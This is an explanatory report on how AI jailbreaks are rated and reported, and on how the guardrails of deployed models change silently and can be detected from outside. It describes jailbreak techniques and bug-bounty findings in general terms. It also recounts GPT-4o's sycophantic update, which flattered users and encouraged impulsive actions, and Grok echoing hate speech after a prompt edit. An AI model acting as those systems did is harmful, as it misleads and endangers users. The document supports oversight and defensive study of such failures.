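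If Anthropic's test of weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would also rate CJS-0. If both sides had agreed on a scale in June, they could have focused on the narrower question of whether other available models could produce the same results. They could have tested that in days. The dispute might still have continued, because Anthropic helped write the rule that makes this question decisive, and an official worried about what the technique might make possible next could have argued for a higher rating.

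Because the score depends on what other tools already offer, a jailbreak of a well-guarded model scores low if a rival's poorly guarded model will give the same help with an attack. That is sensible for deciding which gap to close first, since closing this one would not stop the attacker. But if every provider reasoned this way, each could treat its own jailbreaks as minor because the others had not fixed theirs.

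### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By early November, the Frontier Model Forum, which includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to it, though the outlet could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in the Forum's version. Three of the criteria have new names, which Kumari's *Explained* also reports, and the scoring differs somewhat.

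| | Anthropic's draft (July 2026) | Forum's Version 1.0 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| Range of uses | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| Effort to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| Effort to obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4, for expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 3, for attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
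| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum scores each criterion from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Separating the two lets a provider see whether a rating is high because the jailbreak is dangerous or because it is easy to use. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating, so a technique that offers little beyond existing tools can't be rated critical just because it is widely known. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still do harm, and that the provider should handle it through its ordinary policies and security practices.

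Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes Northgate's model discover obscure flaws in payment software, which no other public model can do. The search took months on a large computing cluster, and the technique works only if a skilled user steers the model through a long conversation. On the Forum's scale, a reviewer might give the jailbreak 2 for capability gain, because the model does more than existing tools but less than it could without guardrails, and 1 for scope, because the technique works on several payment systems but for no other kind of attack. The reviewer might then give it 1 for ease of deployment, because it needs a skilled user, and 0 for ease of discovery, because the search took so much time and computing power. The first two scores add up to 3 out of 6 for severity and the last two to 1 out of 6 for likelihood, for a total of 4 out of 12.

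If someone then publishes the technique with a program that automates the conversation, ease of deployment and ease of discovery both rise to 3, raising the total to 9, although the model and its answers haven't changed. If another company releases a model a year later that finds these flaws without a jailbreak, capability gain falls to 0, and the rating on Anthropic's scale would be CJS-0. A second reviewer could reasonably disagree with some of these scores, especially those in the middle of the range.

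The Forum is collecting comments on Version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on it before then.

Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber sees its history as a warning. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is reachable, and the US cyber defence agency recently stopped using it to set repair deadlines for government networks. Jailbreak scores have a similar limitation. A technique gets the same score whether it works on a customer service chatbot or on an AI agent that can operate a company's servers, where it is far more dangerous.

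Resilient Cyber also questions whether AI companies should own a scale for rating failures of their own models. It would prefer that an independent organization own it, such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI. Its author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral, but AI companies do have the conflict of interest he describes.

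Other scales can rank the same jailbreak quite differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and harmful subjects on which the technique works, and fidelity is a rating of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula has no term for capability gain, so this technique would still score 6.95 if attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere. In that case, it would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

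### Where a researcher can send a report

Amazon is a large company and a partner of Anthropic's. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak has a harder time, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The two object that many providers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, that existing channels usually require a restrictive non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and that providers grade the reports themselves by unpublished standards.

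Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with concrete reporting routes. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. Its current programme runs all year on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to its most advanced model with the live classifiers switched on, so they test much the same system customers use.

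In return, participants give up the right to publish. Anthropic's rules forbid them to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's NDA covers all findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a provider needs time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. But an NDA with no end date conceals how often guardrails fail and how long repairs take. It may also prevent a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

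They say that people who aren't accepted, or who refuse to sign, have nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving such weapons. This seems slightly too strong, because one version of Anthropic's ordinary security bounty policy excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. That is still much less than a disclosure process, since it comes with no promise of a reply, a fix or permission to publish.

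Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a provider can be more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding at a time agreed with Anthropic. The company has also promised a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that Anthropic opened this channel because of government pressure after the June suspension, since it kept stricter rules for weapons jailbreaks, which could be at least as dangerous. The timing supports their view, but Anthropic may also have kept the stricter rules because a leaked jailbreak for biological weapons could do harm that no later fix would undo.

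Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google says this is because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers people to use the reporting tools inside its products. This reason has some merit, since a new classifier can take weeks to tune.

Providers should accept jailbreak reports even if a fix will be slow, and some fixes are fairly quick. Anthropic trained its June classifier in under three weeks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools, they found a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak technique, as opposed to a single bad answer. They received no acknowledgement after using the button, and the form came with a warning that Google might take no action.

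Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI was worse. In October 2025, he sent a universal jailbreak to the company's address for such problems, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Any provider should want to read a report like this, though one case doesn't show how xAI treats reports in general.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record that a company knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this explains any particular case, and understaffing could cause the same silence.

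Well-connected organisations also have trouble agreeing with providers on how serious a jailbreak is. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release. Gleave says the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee any action. A provider that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has an incentive to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Gleave has an interest too, because his organisation's work depends on people taking jailbreaks seriously. An agreed public severity scale would make it easier to check both sides' ratings.

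He and Barton-Cooper want providers to publish their grading standards, allow appeals to an independent expert, and limit NDAs so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. The clearinghouse would notify every affected provider at once, set a deadline before publication, and release statistics on how long repairs take. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process.

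A clearinghouse still depends on providers choosing to respond. It could have forwarded Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, recorded the date and warned other companies with the same weakness, but only xAI could have changed Grok's guardrails.

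## How do guardrails change while the model name stays the same?

In July 2025, three months before Barton-Cooper sent xAI his report, the company accidentally weakened Grok's guardrails. An update that left the chatbot's name unchanged restored old instructions to its system prompt, and for 16 hours Grok echoed hate speech from the posts it was answering.

Any layer of a served system can change while the model's name stays the same. Besides new weights and edited prompts, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists less obvious causes, such as the graphics chip and the compiler that translates the software for it.

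### What counts as a silent change

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it. Their working definition counts a change as disclosed only if the provider links it to a named version and an effective date, so a general statement that a company keeps improving its models would not be enough. Anthropic's change to Fable 5's biology classifier counts as announced because the company issued a dated notice about it.

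The definition sets no deadline for disclosure. A provider that explains a change six weeks late has still disclosed it, but its deployers have spent those weeks coping with the change without knowing the cause. It matters whether a provider announces a change beforehand, explains it afterwards or never discloses it, because only advance notice gives deployers time to test their products before the change takes effect.

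### New weights behind an old name

DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` is the best-documented example. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten dated releases under that name, from 17 May 2024 to 1 December 2025. A deployer that tested its product on 21 September 2025 would have reached a different model the next day and another one a week later.

Every entry gives a version and a date, so DeepSeek did disclose these changes. But the entries describe upgrades it had already made, so a deployer who relied on them would have learned of each change only once it was live. DeepSeek gave more notice when it retired the name. In April 2026, it announced that `deepseek-chat` would stop working on 24 July and would point to another model, V4-Flash, until then.

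In the entries, DeepSeek mostly reports better scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and never gives a refusal rate for harmful requests. In June 2024, it wrote that the model had become much better at playing characters on request. Role play is a common form of jailbreak, but DeepSeek did not say whether the model still refused harmful requests while in character. Any of the ten releases could have changed the model's trained refusals, but the log does not show whether any did.

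Other companies' release notes have similar gaps. Of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight publish release notes, but four document changes in the behaviour of particular versions and two flag changes relevant to safety. Google's Vertex AI has aliases that automatically switch to the latest stable model, and the hosting company Groq (unrelated to Grok) has redirected requests for older Llama models to newer ones.

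Even when a model name includes a version number, requests can go to a different version. Since 10 September 2026, DeepSeek has sent requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to the newer V4.1 Flash, a temporary arrangement meant to keep old software working. DeepSeek also does not always update its chatbot and API together. It updated only the API in July 2026, but both together in October.

### Edited system prompts

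Changing a system prompt is much faster than retraining a model, and an employee acting alone can do it. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok on the social network X.

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a request to confirm a baseball player's salary, which Grok answered by discussing claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Such replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. Users could see that something was wrong, but xAI did not explain the cause until late the next day, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than 24 hours.

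xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). IT-Online reported that the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.

The July incident showed the limits of that promise. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the faulty update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The company noticed the bad replies the next morning and ran experiments to find the instructions that caused them. In an explanation on X, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the Grok account blamed three passages in the instructions. One told the chatbot to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. This led Grok to go along with earlier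 posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

Another of the three passages told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and he suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically.

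xAI explained both changes afterwards and announced neither beforehand. The July update changed safety behaviour, because Grok became less likely to refuse. The May edit made Grok's answers irrelevant and politically slanted, but xAI's account contains no sign that it made the chatbot more willing to help with harmful requests.

### A model update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and reversed the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

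Someone who used GPT-4o throughout that week could therefore have received answers from the old weights on Wednesday, the new weights on Saturday, the new weights with a different system prompt early on Monday, and the old weights again the following Wednesday.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. A test that only counted refusals of dangerous requests could easily have missed this change in safety behaviour.

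OpenAI's own tests missed the sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The company believes several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

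OpenAI disclosed the update only partially. It admits that it "didn't proactively announce" the change because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. Users could still find out that something had changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that the company described improvements to memory and scientific skills, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. Users could not have learned from the description of those improvements that the model would encourage impulsive actions.

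OpenAI later blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account on 2 May, it promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to list their known limitations.

### Sensitive conversations sent to another model

OpenAI did give notice of its next large change to how ChatGPT handles distressed users. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

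Later that month, users reacted strongly to changes in GPT-4o's answers. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the router. Willison (2025) quotes his statement that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 for a single message and then switch back. The Decoder observed that the safeguard's scope had grown from moments of "acute distress" in the September announcement to any sensitive or emotional topic in Turley's statement.

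OpenAI announced the plan beforehand, but explained the start of the test and its wider scope only after users had noticed the effects. ChatGPT named the active model only if a user asked, and because the router worked message by message, the user had to suspect a switch to know when to ask. The test changed safety behaviour, since its purpose was to handle certain conversations with more care.

OpenAI then updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, after more than 170 mental health experts had helped the company improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that the update cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. A user who sent ChatGPT the same distressed message in mid-September and mid-October, and got a more careful answer the second time, could not have told from the answer alone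 whether the router or the updated model was responsible.

### Faults in serving

Guardrails and general quality can also change when nobody intends to change the model at all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
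- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally produced wildly unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a compiler fault that could make the software overlook the most probable next word.

Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory. Misrouting also varied by host, and on Amazon Bedrock it never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

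Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. By 12 September, it had announced on its status page that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025), and it published the full explanation on 17 September. The causes were accidental, so the company could not have announced them beforehand, but it could have acknowledged the problem sooner.

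Anthropic reported worse answers but did not report weaker guardrails, so the case is evidence only of a change in quality. The compiler fault could in principle have affected refusals, because they depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found. If the software missed the most likely first word, a model about to refuse might have started its answer differently.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes users' complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to three changes in March and April 2026, none of which altered the models themselves. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning and explained why in a message inside the product at the time. On 26 March, a faulty update began deleting the model's earlier reasoning during some sessions, which made it forgetful. On 16 April, a new line in the system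 prompt told the models to keep most final answers under 100 words, which contributed to worse coding. One test, which removed such lines from the prompt to measure their effect, found that they had lowered performance by 3%.

Anthropic reversed or fixed all three by 20 April and explained them together afterwards. The API was unaffected, so developers using the same model there would not have had these problems.

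### A filter added by the host

A guardrail can also depend on where a customer buys the model. Microsoft's Azure cloud adds the default content filter that Abraham and Bucknall found. If a clinic moved its GPT-5 assistant from OpenAI's API to Azure, the filter could block answers to some questions even if the model and system prompt stayed the same. Patients would see only that an answer was missing, and the clinic's developers might wrongly blame OpenAI.

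This is a difference in safety behaviour, but it is not a silent change because Microsoft discloses the filter publicly. Developers can read about it in the host's documentation before moving.

DeepSeek, by contrast, left a similar feature off by default. On 13 November 2026, it gave developers who use its API a check that reviews requests and answers and returns a marker when it finds a risk. Its chatbot already had safety measures of this kind. DeepSeek advises any developer who serves the public to switch the check on.

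Hosts disclose much less about numerical precision. Of the seven that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI states the precision at which it serves each model. The other six could store a model's weights at lower precision to save money, and customers could not tell from the documentation. The study did not measure whether lower precision changes how often a model refuses.

### Changes that nobody discloses

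In each of these cases, the company eventually disclosed at least the change itself. Undisclosed changes could still be common, because cases become well known when a company explains itself or when the behaviour is so strange that users complain publicly. Grok's reply about a baseball player's salary was hard to miss. But if a retrained classifier began blocking an extra 3% of questions about medicines, most of the people affected would probably assume they had worded their question badly.

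Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found one possible example of an unannounced change while testing Claude models through the web interface. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. The failure may also have been chance, since they ran each prompt only three to five times, and elsewhere in the study identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another. The test also checked the quality of code, not whether the model refused a request.

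### A question answered in March and refused in June

Suppose the clinic's assistant asks its model whether a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin can safely take ibuprofen. On 10 March, the model gives a careful answer. On 10 June, the assistant sends exactly the same question under the same model name and gets a refusal. Several things could have changed:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
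|---|---|
| The provider moved the alias to new weights | Release notes record a move, and the old snapshot still answers |
| Someone edited the system prompt | The question gets an answer when the clinic restores the March prompt |
| The provider retrained a classifier | The API reports a classifier block, or a dated notice describes the change |
| A router sent the question to another model | A label or notice names a different model |
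| A serving fault affected the answer | Unrelated answers also got worse, and the refusals stop after a repair |
| The host added or tightened a filter | The developer's own API still answers the same question |
| The rest of the request was different | The clinic's logs show a changed setting, attachment or earlier message |
| Nothing changed except chance | Repeated runs on the same day produce both answers and refusals |

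The clinic should first check whether the difference is due to chance, because that only requires sending the question again. If an unchanged system refused this question 20% of the time, the probability of an answer in March followed by a refusal in June would be 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. One answer and one refusal are therefore weak evidence of a change.

Suppose the clinic now sends the question 20 times and gets 14 refusals. If the true refusal rate were still 20% and the runs were independent, the chance of 14 or more refusals would be about two in a million. But the clinic has only one saved answer from March, so it does not know that the rate was 20% then. A system that refused 70% of the time would still have answered three times in ten. To show that something had changed, the clinic would also need repeated runs from March, or access to the system as it was then.

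If the clinic had recorded 20 runs in March with only one refusal, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference. The clinic could then send the question to the old snapshot, if the provider still offers it. If the old snapshot now refuses just as often, a classifier, a router or a filter is a more likely cause than new weights. If the old snapshot answers while the new one refuses, new weights are the most likely cause, although the provider may also apply different classifiers to the two models.

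Routing is harder to confirm. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose API responses disclosed where it had routed a request. Without a notice from the provider, the clinic might not be able to tell whether a classifier had become stricter or a router had sent its question to a more cautious model. Two changes may also have happened in the same three months, as they did in ChatGPT that autumn. In that case, restoring one part of the system might bring back only some of the answers.

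## How can outsiders detect an unannounced change?

The clinic could not tell why its model had stopped answering the warfarin question, because it had saved only one answer from March. Researchers have developed several ways to test whether a service has changed by sampling it regularly from outside. The cheapest costs less than a dollar a year per service.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made the best-known early comparison. They sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Some of the largest differences were in GPT-4's willingness to answer:

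| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answered them with a popular jailbreak added | 78% | 31% |
| Gave an opinion on survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Correctly classified numbers as prime or not | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |

GPT-3.5, by contrast, rose from 2% to 8% on the sensitive questions. The jailbreak worked on it almost every time in both months.

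*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the study measured a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers inferred. A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, which the developer does not repeat, while later training often changes how it behaves. The first version of the study tested the models only on prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime".

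The figures in the table come from a revised version with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. GPT-4's score still fell, to about what it would get by always giving the same answer. But Chen and colleagues used an easier test than Narayanan and Kapoor, who excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, so the March version may just have recognised the easy ones. The code result supports the objection more clearly. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, and once the researchers removed them, its success rate was 70%, up from 52% in March.

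The distinction between a model's capabilities and its behaviour matters less for guardrails, because a refusal is a behaviour. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to explain it.

Any search for silent updates needs to measure how much a model's answers vary when the model has not changed. Chen and colleagues did this for the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 by asking each version the survey questions twice. The repeat produced different answers 2.8% of the time in the March version and 7.0% in the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers differed, far more than chance variation would explain. OpenAI openly listed the two as different versions, so the study did not catch a silent update.

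*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that studies of this kind never state their resolution, the smallest change they could have detected. It also describes a study that more closely matches the clinic's problem. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

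### Comparing samples of text

Instead of marking answers right or wrong, an outsider can ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same system. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this question into a statistical test. The tester sends about 25 prompts roughly ten times each, on two dates or to two providers. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is:

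average matches within set 1 + average matches within set 2 − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average. If nothing has changed, answers from different sets should also match at about 12, and the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different sets match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

The tester can use a permutation test to find out whether chance could produce a distance of 6. The tester mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two new sets, and calculates the distance again. After a thousand such shuffles, the share that reach 6 or more is the p-value. If it is very small, the two original sets probably came from different systems.

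In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as lower numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then tried it on four of Meta's Llama models, as served by nine companies' APIs in summer 2024. Of the 31 endpoints (each one model served by one company), 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as a different company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that could alter the output. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

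Anyone can download Llama's weights and use them as a reference. For a closed model such as Claude, outsiders can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and warns that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the real model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

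### Tracking the probability of one token

Before writing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The text shows only the chosen token, but some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely ones, usually 5 to 20 of them. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 60% becomes −0.51 and 1% becomes −4.6.

Outsiders can use log probabilities to detect changes that are almost invisible in the text. Suppose an update lowers the probability of one token from 60% to 57%. Someone who sees only the text would need about 4,200 answers from before the update and 4,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. With access to the log probability, they would see it fall from −0.51 to −0.56.

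*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and tracks the log probabilities returned with it. Such a simple prompt can work because further training or lower precision typically alters all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities even on prompts unrelated to the change. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

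An unchanged model does not return exactly the same log probabilities every time, partly because the provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. The monitor therefore averages over repeated requests. For each token, it takes the average log probability in an earlier set of responses and in a later set, and then the size of the difference between them. The test statistic, S, is the mean of these differences over all n tokens:

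S = (|difference for token 1| + … + |difference for token n|) / n

Suppose three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 last week and average −0.7, −1.1 and −3.6 today. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so S is 0.3. If a token is missing from a response, the monitor gives it the lowest value in that response.

In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues used a permutation test to decide whether S was too large to be due to chance. They made 290 altered copies of five small open models. Some copies had one extra training step, while others had many of their weights removed. The detection score below is the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5.

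| Method | What it reads | Detection score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from the academic test MMLU | Answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, monitoring an endpoint this way costs 14 cents a year, so a university group could monitor hundreds of them. A separate project that ran a broader set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

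### Four months of hourly checks

In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers for changes every hour for more than four months, although they did not monitor every endpoint for the whole period. Monitoring time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A conventional 5% threshold would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no provider had changed anything.

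They therefore used a much stricter rule. Each hour, they compared two adjacent groups of 24 responses and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the tokens had typically become about 2.7 times more or less likely. This rule would have missed many of the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

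The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, from seven of the ten providers. That is 0.86 a year per endpoint, or about one every fourteen months. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, with xAI at 0.4. Because OpenAI's 19 endpoints were monitored for only 6.9 years in total, its true rate could still be as high as 0.43 a year by the rule of three.

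Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, even though the published files do not change. About four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models, so most of the changes would have turned up there anyway. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google, so these rates cannot be applied to Claude or Gemini.

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that all 37 changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius, two other hosting companies, said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

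### Inputs on which a model is nearly undecided

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method that needs only the model's output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

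Near-ties react to small changes because of a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. If only two tokens are in contention and the model's internal scores for them differ by d, the probability of the leading one at temperature T is:

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose the two tokens are tied, so each appears half the time, and a small update raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and the other token almost never appears. On an ordinary prompt where the leading token's score is ahead by 2, the same update has no visible effect at this low temperature, because the model picks the leading token almost every time both before and after the update.

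Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. This is apparently because computers round the scores and because small fluctuations between requests can tip a near-tie either way. To find ties, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one first token. They tried up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint and found at least one border input on 76% of 131 endpoints without paying for extra reasoning.

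The researchers had already monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days. They first sampled up to five border inputs 50 times each on every endpoint, then sampled each input three more times a day. With only three samples, an unchanged input with two equally likely tokens has a 25% chance of giving the same token every time, which looks like a change. But the chance that five such inputs all do this on the same day is about 0.1%, and the researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

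Eight endpoints changed in that time. The host's own changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, Together AI recorded that it would now send requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. The researchers suspect that two other changes, both to the same DeepSeek model at different hosts, were similar swaps, but their only evidence is the timing of another Together AI changelog entry.

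Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 a year per endpoint, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The rates are not directly comparable, because this study sampled only cheap endpoints and used a different rule for flagging a change. Both suggest that a deployer using an open-weight model through a hosting company should expect a noticeable change within about a year.

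Hourly monitoring with border inputs would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method scored 0.90 on an enlarged version of the laboratory test. It fails when a provider hides a model's reasoning, because outsiders then can't see the first token the model writes. For this reason, the researchers couldn't test two OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock.

### Tracking political answers

A monitor that sends "x" can show that a model has changed, but not what answers people now get. To find that out, researchers have to ask the model the same substantive questions repeatedly. Politics is a natural subject because many people consult chatbots about it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 39% of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics, even if only rarely.

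*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira et al., 2026) put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral but moved slightly to the right over time. They also became less certain, with more hedging. The shifts varied in size by topic and model, and they often coincided with a new version's release. Much of the drift may therefore come from announced updates, though a release note would be unlikely to mention a political shift.

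Vasilyev (2026) took more frequent measurements in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to rate 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. He used the ordinary chat interfaces, not the APIs.

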